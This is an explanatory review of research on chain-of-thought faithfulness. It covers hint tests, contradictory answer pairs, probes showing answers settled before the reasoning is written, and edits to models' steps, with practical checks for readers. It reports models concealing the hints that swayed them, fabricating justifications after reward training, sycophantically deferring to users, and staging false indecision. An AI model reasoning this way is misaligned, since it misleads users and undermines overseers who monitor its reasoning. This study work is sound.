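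The test works because only the hint differs between the two prompts. Still, Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers about 1% to 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when a hint was present. So in a minority of the cases where a model changed its answer without mentioning the hint, the hint may not have influenced it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers on reasoning tasks, but their explanations rarely mentioned the features. None of the models, which included GPT-3.5, had built-in reasoning.

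### Reasoning models and older chat models

Chua and Evans tested whether reasoning models do better by comparing three of them with their ordinary counterparts and several other chat models. Every prompt included "Let's think step by step", so the ordinary models received the same request that people type into a chat window. The table gives the percentage of switched answers in which the model described the hint's influence.

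| Hint | QwQ-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside one option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

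Reasoning models acknowledged the first three hints far more often. Their advantage nearly disappears in the last two rows, which are closer to ordinary conversation. If a user objects to an answer, the model may give a new one with new reasoning, but it will almost never mention that the objection changed its answer.

A user's own opinion can also influence the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested two older families of open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, with the line "I think the answer is X." On knowledge questions, 109 chains of thought ended with the model giving in to the user, and none of them mentioned the user's opinion. Reasoning did make the models give in less often, mainly on arithmetic. After the last stage of Tulu's training, the model gave in on 90% of arithmetic questions when it answered directly and on 1% when it reasoned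 first. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 96% to 65%. Written steps can evidently weaken an influence without revealing it, especially where the model can work out the answer itself.

Chua and Evans suspect that training explains why reasoning models more often acknowledge what influenced their answers. DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers, which don't depend on how its reasoning is worded. Ordinary chat models learn partly from a reward model, which scores whole responses by what people tend to prefer, and a confident explanation may score better than one that defers to a professor. To test this, Chua and Evans had GPT-4o act as a reward model. It gave the misleading response about the Hohokam a 9 and the honest one a 0, and it preferred the unfaithful responses across all the models and hints they tested. The evidence is indirect, since GPT-4o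 was not the reward model used to train any of these systems.

Reasoning models name what influenced their answers more often than older models do, but in one study's tests they still usually left it out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 several kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and fake metadata that contained the answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. For a class of hints that included a claim of unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

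The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions. Training Claude to make more use of its reasoning on difficult mathematics and coding problems at first increased how often it mentioned the hints, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

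In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Often it left out the hint and made up a justification it had no basis for. For example, when asked which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint pointing wrongly to fish, a model might write a long argument for fish and never mention the hint.

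Chen and colleagues point out that their scenarios were contrived and that the questions were all multiple choice. An important further limitation is that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought.

### Four figures for one model

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. One was DeepSeek-R1, so there are now several estimates for that model.

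| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Hints | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Average over several kinds | 39 |
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion only | 59 |
| Young, strict judge | All text hints combined | 74.8 |
| Young, keyword search and panel | Same responses as the row above | 94.8 |

Young attributes the gap between 39% and 74.8% to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement. The last two rows score the same text, so the first two reasons can't explain the difference between them. One method used a program to search the text for phrases such as "the professor said", and a panel of three models voted on any text without a match. The other used a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint.

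*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined this disagreement across all 10,276 responses in which a text hint changed the answer.

| Hint | Keyword search and panel (%) | Strict judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| "You previously chose this answer" | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Metadata containing the answer | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| What the automatic grader expects | 80.6 | 77.7 |
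| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| All | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The difference is clearest with the professor's opinion. In 883 cases the first method found an acknowledgement and the strict judge didn't, while the reverse happened only twice. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the judge didn't count them as presenting the professor's view as a reason for the answer. A model might note that a professor favours B, work through the options, and then choose B as if it had reached that answer independently. Such reasoning is fairly complete but misrepresents how the hint affected the answer.

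The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the keyword search and panel, and seventh under the strict judge. A single published percentage therefore depends as much on the judge as on the model. But even by the most generous method, about one response in six did not acknowledge what influenced the answer.

Under the strict judge, the models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the variation. Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules and least often acknowledged social pressure, such as pressure to agree with an expert or stick to an earlier answer. This difference between hints is more informative for ordinary use, because people who use chat models seldom paste in a stolen answer key but often mention what they or someone else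 already thinks.

### Preferences the model picks up from context

Real influences are also less explicit than "the answer is B". A chat model may infer a user's politics from a pasted email, or learn them from stored notes, and shape its answer to match. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

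Each of their 100 scenarios asks for a view on something contestable, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also reveals the user's leaning, either explicitly in a short summary or implicitly through raw material like emails, messages or browsing history. The material appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when a model looks something up. Among the answers that followed the user's leaning, the researchers counted those whose reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. This is stricter than checking whether the reasoning mentions the leaning, because a model can note that the user is conservative without writing that it will answer accordingly.

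All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue was implicit, and less often when it came from a tool result than from a user message. The second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Difficulty understanding the implicit cues doesn't seem to fully explain the first difference. Eleven of the models rated how clearly each cue revealed the preference, and the gap between explicit and implicit cues remained when the researchers compared cues with similar ratings.

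The reasoning may sometimes leave out the user's leaning because the answer matched it by chance, and the model made no decision to follow the user. Answers matched the user's leaning in 43% to 58% of the cases the researchers analysed, depending on the condition. They kept only cases where the model had not committed itself without the cue, but an answer that takes a side will sometimes match the user's by luck.

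Gema and colleagues also tested a standing instruction similar to asking a model to state its assumptions. It told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how that information shaped the answer. The instruction reduced how often GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models followed cues from tools without saying so. For the three Qwen 3.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B, its main effect was to increase how often they followed cues in the user's message without saying so.

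More reasoning didn't reliably help either. At higher reasoning effort, both GPT-OSS models were less likely to follow cues without mentioning them, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change between its two settings.

Much less is public about the leading commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. None of the three reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic publishes a score for unfaithful thinking. Its audits consistently find such thinking in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggested that in some scenarios the model's reasoning was less faithful than that of a previous-generation model. Google DeepMind doesn't report faithfulness tests systematically. Anthropic and OpenAI measure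 faithfulness with different methods, so their results can't show which company's models have more trustworthy reasoning.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

All the evidence so far comes from prompts to which researchers added an influence. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on questions with no added influence. They asked models to think step by step about whether X is bigger than Y, and separately whether Y is bigger than X. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

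One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. It gave that wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. Each response is coherent by itself, so a reader can see that the model changed its standard only by comparing the two. In other pairs, models changed the facts, such as by giving the same film two different release dates.

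The researchers tested 15 leading models from 2024 and early 2025 on 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of flagged pairs, at 13.5%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4%. Reasoning models had much lower shares, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Without thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 1.84%.

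Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks nearly perfect here but poor in Anthropic's hint test, where it mentioned the hint only a quarter of the time. The two figures are compatible because the hint test counts only answers that a known influence changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair of questions, most of which probably involved no strong bias. Their method also detects unfaithfulness only when it leads to contradictory answers.

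A larger thinking budget made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly worse. With 1,024 tokens, it sometimes declined to answer because it lacked information, but with 64,000 it kept thinking and made up reasons to answer yes or no.

Arcuschin and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lean towards "no" and then write reasons for it, or the order of the names may affect which facts the model recalls, and it may then reason from those facts. In the second case, the text would show how the model reached its answer, and the error would come from the facts it recalled. They favour the first explanation but don't regard the matter as settled. Their reasons are partly that the errors are so systematic and partly that the model's internal states contain some information about the bias before the reasoning starts.

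### Unfaithful, or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the central inference of the hint test. A transformer processes many things in parallel, so a chain of thought, which is a single line of sentences, has to leave some of them out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without misrepresenting anything, just as a meeting summary can be accurate and still omit most of the meeting.

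The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that a difficult decision can depend on more factors than anyone could list, and that nobody expects a person's explanation to include them all. That's a fair defence of omitting minor factors, but it's weaker when a model omits a hint that reversed its answer, since a person who changed their vote because of a professor's opinion would usually think it worth mentioning.

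Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three small models without built-in reasoning, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the switched answers came with unfaithful reasoning. They then generated 128 responses to each question instead of one. If $n$ of these switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the probability that a random selection of $k$ switched responses includes at least one mention is

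$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They reasoned that if models omit the hint only because each text is a partial account, at least one text should eventually mention it as the number of attempts, $k$, increases. If the reasoning is unfaithful, the probability of at least one mention should stay flat as $k$ increases.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one response mentioned it rose with more attempts. For Gemma, that chance was close to 90% with 16 responses, while for the two Llama models it rose more slowly and stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made almost no difference for the other two hints, metadata containing the answer and black squares marking it.

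The rise for the professor hint supports the objection up to a point. It shows that these models can put the influence into words and sometimes do, so one silent response doesn't prove that the model is unable to report it. But the probability of at least one mention goes up quickly even when mentions are rare. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

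$$1-0.87^{16}\approx 0.89$$

A model could therefore score near 90% while leaving the professor out of most of its responses, and a user normally reads only one response. A rising curve doesn't rule out unfaithfulness either, because a model that usually gave a false reason and occasionally gave the true one would produce the same curve.

The flat results support the critics. For the metadata and black-square hints, the models never mentioned the hint however many attempts they made, which is real unfaithfulness by Zaman and Srivastava's own criterion. They accept this, and see it as evidence that their measure can distinguish real unfaithfulness from apparent unfaithfulness.

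Zaman and Srivastava also point out that a hint can affect the answer *through* the reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it, which repeated sampling doesn't address. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write an argument for B, and the argument may then lead it to answer B. They found that unmentioned hints did partly work this way. The argument would then be a real cause of the answer, and the text would omit only the hint that led to the argument. But that hint could be what matters most to someone deciding whether to trust the argument.

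### Influences that take work to use

A model can use a hint such as a professor's opinion with almost no effort. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), suggested that this is why models leave such hints out of their written reasoning. A model has no need to write about a clue it can absorb in a single pass, but if the clue takes several steps to work out, the model has to write down at least some of them, for the same reasons that written steps are useful at all.

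METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The problems asked for a whole number, so the models couldn't pick the answer from a list. METR then added 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue was a software note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. A model that then solved the problem must have used the clue. METR also measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing out any reasoning. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

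Across 21,272 responses that used such clues, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors. By contrast, the three hints METR took from Anthropic's experiments were trivial for every model it tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B). METR reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's original test.

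The result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a response counts as faithful if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in working it out. A model that wrote "54 + 4,002 = 4,056" without explaining where the numbers came from could pass. Under a stricter definition that required acknowledging the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The models also tended to ignore clues, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues consistently. The finding is strong evidence that models write out the working they need, but much weaker evidence that they will explain why they are doing it.

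Models also need to write out less of their working than they used to. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that, with no written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can complete half the time tasks that would take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour, but it is a large increase on earlier models. Astra might not need to write out any steps to use a clue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use only by writing them out.

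In the coffee machine example, METR's finding gives the owner some reason to think that a long cost calculation in the thinking text was part of how the model reached its answer. It gives no such assurance about the brother-in-law's passing remark, which the model can absorb as easily as a professor's opinion. The owner can run a small version of the hint test by asking the same question in a new chat without the remark. Answers also vary by chance, so the owner would need a few attempts with and without the remark to be reasonably sure. If the recommendation usually changes when the remark is left out, the remark influenced it, whether or not the model mentioned it.

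## Whether the answer is settled before the steps are written

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it answers 95. Asked how it got there, it describes the method children learn at school: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that one path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95 (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

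The explanation describes a correct way to add, but the model used a different method. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it computing the square root of 64 internally, as its written steps implied. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no evidence of one. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, though, and takes a few hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody can yet use it to check a page of business advice.

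Claude explained its addition after giving the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and may or may not influence it. Reasoning is post-hoc if the model has already settled on its answer internally when it writes the steps, even if the answer appears last in the text.

Researchers look for post-hoc reasoning by cutting the chain of thought short, inserting a mistake into it, or predicting the answer from the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes the text).

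### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the first two kinds of test on a 175-billion-parameter model. They used eight multiple-choice benchmarks, on which the model's chains of thought averaged four sentences. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, had the model answer from what was left, and counted how often the answer matched the one it gave with the full chain.

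To add a mistake, the researchers had another model rewrite one sentence wrongly, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The model's answer clearly depended on the written steps, because when the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

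The table summarises both tests for five of the eight question sets. A score of 0 would mean the answer never changed, and higher scores mean it depended more on the text.

| Question set | Cutting short | Adding a mistake | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
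| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the three easiest science sets. On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so reasoning can influence an answer without improving it.

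Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning can affect the answer and still be unfaithful. Post-hoc reasoning can also be faithful, because a model might settle on an answer for exactly the reasons it then writes down. But if the text had no effect on the answer, there is less reason to expect it to be an accurate account.

### The objection about accuracy

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight question sets, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the same answer both ways more often than the 13-billion-parameter model did. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

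The trouble is that two correct answers to the same question always match. If a model's accuracy is $a$ without a chain of thought and $b$ with one, the share of matching answers must be at least

$$a+b-1$$

On ARC Easy, the large model was right 96% of the time both with and without written steps, so at least 92% of its answers had to match, however it reached them.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested the measure on three other families of models. Weak models often gave matching answers too, but largely because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, the researchers divided the share of matching answers by how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. Accuracy accounted for about 74% of the variation in the corrected measure, compared with 2.5% before the correction. The researchers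 therefore argue that the measure is a poor guide to faithfulness, and they reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically gives less faithful reasoning.

Matching answers show that the model didn't need the text to reach its answer, but the text may still accurately describe how it did so.

Later work has found other relationships between faithfulness and accuracy. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures of faithfulness with human annotators' judgements of individual chains. In its data, 69% of the chains that annotators called unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. Yet among chains with wrong answers, no measure based on the model's behaviour was detectably better than chance at identifying the unfaithful ones. A model that judged the chains by reading them did somewhat better.

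In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compared the earlier steps that logically support each new step with the earlier steps that the model's predictions depended on. They counted any dependence that the logic didn't explain as unfaithful. Unfaithfulness by this measure was consistently associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but its link with correctness was weak or inconsistent. Whether accurate models seem more or less faithful evidently depends on the measure.

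### Reading the answer before the text reveals it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared a cleaned-up version of MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, with the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

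| Method | What it uses | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's activations so far | A probability for each option |
| Forced answer | The same model, made to answer from its unfinished reasoning | A probability for each option |
| Monitor | Only the text so far, read by Gemini 2.5 Flash | The option the text has settled on, or "N/A" |

The probe is a small classifier that the researchers trained to predict which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct.

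On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor couldn't identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually as the models wrote more.

Boppana and colleagues quantified the difference by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the course of a response. A gap near 0 between these rates means the probe or forced answer improved about as quickly as the monitor. A large gap on MMLU means the monitor's accuracy was still rising toward that of the other methods, which could already predict the answer.

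| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to have mostly worked out its answers to the science questions as it wrote. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the hard questions was still about half the size of its gap on the easy ones.

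Text can state an answer after it was settled without being misleading, as an essay does when it saves its conclusion for the end. But some of the text gave a false impression of indecision. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

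Model size also matters. On MMLU, the probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers earlier than those of smaller models trained on its outputs. With the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. If the pattern continues, today's strongest models will settle the answer early on many questions that DeepSeek-R1 had to work through, since they can do far more without writing out steps.

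A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model might not be using that information. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested this by changing the activations. The researchers found a pattern that predicted the final answer before the chain of thought began. When they pushed the activations along that pattern, the models changed their answers. The written reasoning then sometimes used false premises to justify the new answer, and sometimes gave true premises that didn't lead to it. Often the premises were false and the new answer didn't follow from them.

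### Changes of mind in the text

If reasoning models wrote "wait" or reconsidered as often when the answer was already settled as when it was still open, these apparent changes of mind would not be real.

Boppana and colleagues checked this on 522 of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses. In 215 of them, the probe was at least 90% confident in one option from start to finish. Those responses contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Changes of mind in the text therefore tend to go with real uncertainty about the answer. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, but they still occurred about half as often in the consistently confident responses as in the rest.

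In some responses, the text and the activations changed together. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3, the probe at first predicted an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. When the model identified the difference between the versions, the text and the probe's prediction both switched to another option.

Written reconsiderations and shifts in the probe's prediction didn't occur in a consistent order. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift as in other stretches of text. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and with GPT-OSS the written changes tended to come first. The results also varied a lot with how the researchers defined a shift and how many steps they looked at. A "wait" in the text is therefore a sign that the answer was probably in doubt at some point, but it doesn't reliably show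 when the answer changed.

### The point at which the answer settles

A model can start reasoning without a settled answer and then settle on one long before it finishes writing its steps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where this happens in three smaller open reasoning models, using mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They kept only chains of thought that had clearly helped, meaning that the model got the question wrong without reasoning and was much more confident in the correct answer with it.

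They cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer. If $p_i$ is its confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, the sentence's contribution is

$$\Delta_i=p_i-p_{i-1}$$

They called the sentence with the largest contribution the "commitment boundary". For gpt-oss-20b, that contribution was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer usually settled abruptly.

Before the boundary, the models sometimes leaned confidently towards a different answer and then dropped it. Chains in which this happened were more than twice as long on average, so much of the extra writing seems to have gone into choosing between real candidates. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the text for Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that its position depends more on the model family than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues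 emphasise difficulty. The selection of questions may explain part of the disagreement, because it removed the easy ones that a model could answer correctly straight away.

The researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics to test whether the text after the boundary still affected the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
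|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The researchers left the original working in place when they altered the later numbers, but when they altered the earlier ones, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that could correct it. Altering half of the later numbers also changed 28% of the answers, so the model was not ignoring that part of the text.

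Much of the text after the boundary was hedging and rechecking. Scalena and colleagues call this text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. But a check that finds no mistake should leave the answer unchanged, so testing whether the checking works would require cases where the settled answer is wrong. Scalena and colleagues also warn against treating the later text as useless, since it might help the model judge its confidence or answer a follow-up question.

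### Editing the steps or assumptions

A user can correct a model's list of assumptions, but the correction helps only if the answer reflects it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests this on lists and other intermediate steps that determine the answer by a fixed rule. In one task, the model marks each item on a chemistry rubric true or false, and the grade is the total for the items marked true. If someone switches an item between true and false, only one new grade is correct.

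They tested 12 open models, with any built-in reasoning switched off. Each model wrote its intermediate steps and gave an answer. The researchers then edited the steps and asked for the answer again. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B:

| Task | What the researchers edited | Answer matched the original steps (%) | Answer matched the edited steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric items | 83 | 83 |
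| Checking a statement against a table | The query used to check it | 66 | 77 |
| Checking a factual claim | Answers to yes-or-no sub-questions | 45 | 12 |
| Predicting a program's output | A variable's value partway through | 74 | 17 |

The answer usually followed the edit when the model needed the list, as in grading. It rarely did when the model could answer without the steps. For instance, the program was still in the prompt, so a model could work out the output from the code and ignore the edited value. Ignoring it isn't necessarily a fault, because the edit had made the steps wrong. But it means the written steps weren't controlling the answer, even though the two had usually agreed before the edit.

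Models more often followed an edit that added an error to correct steps than one that fixed an error. This is a problem for users, who normally want to correct mistakes. However, the steps that needed correcting probably came from harder questions, which may explain some of the difference.

Firmer instructions didn't reliably help. Somov and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to treat the edited steps as the ultimate truth. Its answers then matched the steps both before and after the edit in 63% of grading cases, up from 52%, but in 21% of claim-checking cases, down from 31%. Having the model pass the steps to a program that applied the rule worked much better. In most of the model and task combinations they tried, edits then caused almost no loss of consistency.

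These edits are only a partial guide to assumptions in ordinary advice, because an assumption about a new shop's customers rarely determines whether to open it in the way a rubric determines a grade. The experiment also doesn't show how reasoning models respond when a user corrects an assumption in a new message.

### Testing a numerical analysis

A reader can run a version of this test on any analysis with a formula behind it. Suppose someone asks how long solar panels would take to pay for themselves, and the model answers ten years. It lists its assumptions as a cost of £7,000, an output of 4,000 units of electricity a year, a saving of 25p for each unit used at home, and a payment of 10p for each unit sold. It also assumes that the household uses half of the output. If $s$ is the share used at home, the payback time in years is

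$$\frac{7{,}000}{4{,}000\,[\,0.25s+0.10(1-s)\,]}$$

which is 10 when $s$ is 0.5. A household that is out all day might use only a quarter, and the formula then gives 12.7 years. The test has four steps:

1. Work out the new answer by hand or in a spreadsheet before asking the model.
2. Start a new chat, paste in the question and the original list, and check that the model still answers ten years.
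3. Do the same in another new chat with only the share used at home changed to a quarter.
4. Change something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the panels last 20 or 25 years, and check that the answer stays at ten.

As with the coffee machine question, each version is worth repeating a few times.

If the model answers 12.7 years, the analysis responds correctly to that assumption. This doesn't prove that the model derived the original ten years from its list of assumptions. It might have started from a familiar figure of about ten years and chosen assumptions that fitted it, and the list would look the same either way. Passing this test also doesn't show that the assumptions are true or that the list is complete.

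If the model still answers ten years, something is wrong with the new analysis, but the original assumptions may still have influenced the original answer. The model may have made an arithmetic mistake or ignored a share it treated as unrealistic. Asking for the working and checking it against the formula can help distinguish these cases. An answer of 11 years would suggest that the assumption had some influence but the calculation was wrong.

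The test is much weaker for a recommendation such as "buy the panels", because without a formula the reader doesn't know how large a change in the assumption should reverse the advice. If the recommendation doesn't change, the model may have ignored the new assumption, or buying may still be worthwhile at 12.7 years.

For the numerical part, the reader can ask the model for spreadsheet formulas instead of a finished figure. The payback time will then follow every change to the listed assumptions, much as the answers did when Somov and colleagues had a program apply the rule. The spreadsheet still won't show why the model assumed that the household uses half of the output, or that it left out the cost of replacing the inverter.

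## The steps a reader sees, and whether they help catch errors

A householder can ask the model why it assumed they use half of their solar output, but the model writes its explanation after making the estimate. Asking for steps at the start has a similar problem with a reasoning model, because it writes those steps only after its thinking text.

The user usually can't compare the two texts, because the main AI companies show at most a summary of the thinking. Anthropic also sends developers the full reasoning, but encrypted. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company provides the raw text for its open-weight gpt-oss models but not for the models it hosts.

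Models no longer always finish thinking before they write visible text. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can write visible text before thinking and between stretches of it, and developers can request a short opening so that users wait less. Steps in that opening could influence the later thinking, but they could also describe a plan that the model then drops.

### What the reply leaves out

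Open-weight models let researchers read both the thinking text and the reply. For the hint test in *Lie to Me*, Young also searched each text for words that would acknowledge the planted hint. The table shows how often each contained such a word when the model had followed the hint.

| Model | Thinking text (%) | Reply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
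| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |

Most of GPT-OSS-120B's replies were a single letter, with no reasoning in which it could mention a hint. The prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask for steps. The model's zero therefore doesn't show what it would have written for a user who asked it to show its work.

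Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 responses in which the model followed a hint by whether the thinking text and the reply mentioned that hint. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, only the thinking text in 55.4%, only the reply in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%. When a reply mentioned the hint, the thinking text nearly always did too, but a reply that didn't mention it was weak evidence that the hint had no influence.

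Young also read more than 60 of the responses. The hint most commonly disappeared because the reply gave only the answer letter. Some replies used a euphemism, such as "according to the given information" for a stolen answer key. For someone who has asked for steps, the most worrying replies were those that contained a new argument. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text gave a medical reason for option B, but the hint pointed to D. The reply chose D and argued that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on a catheter. According to Young, that argument appeared nowhere in the thinking text.

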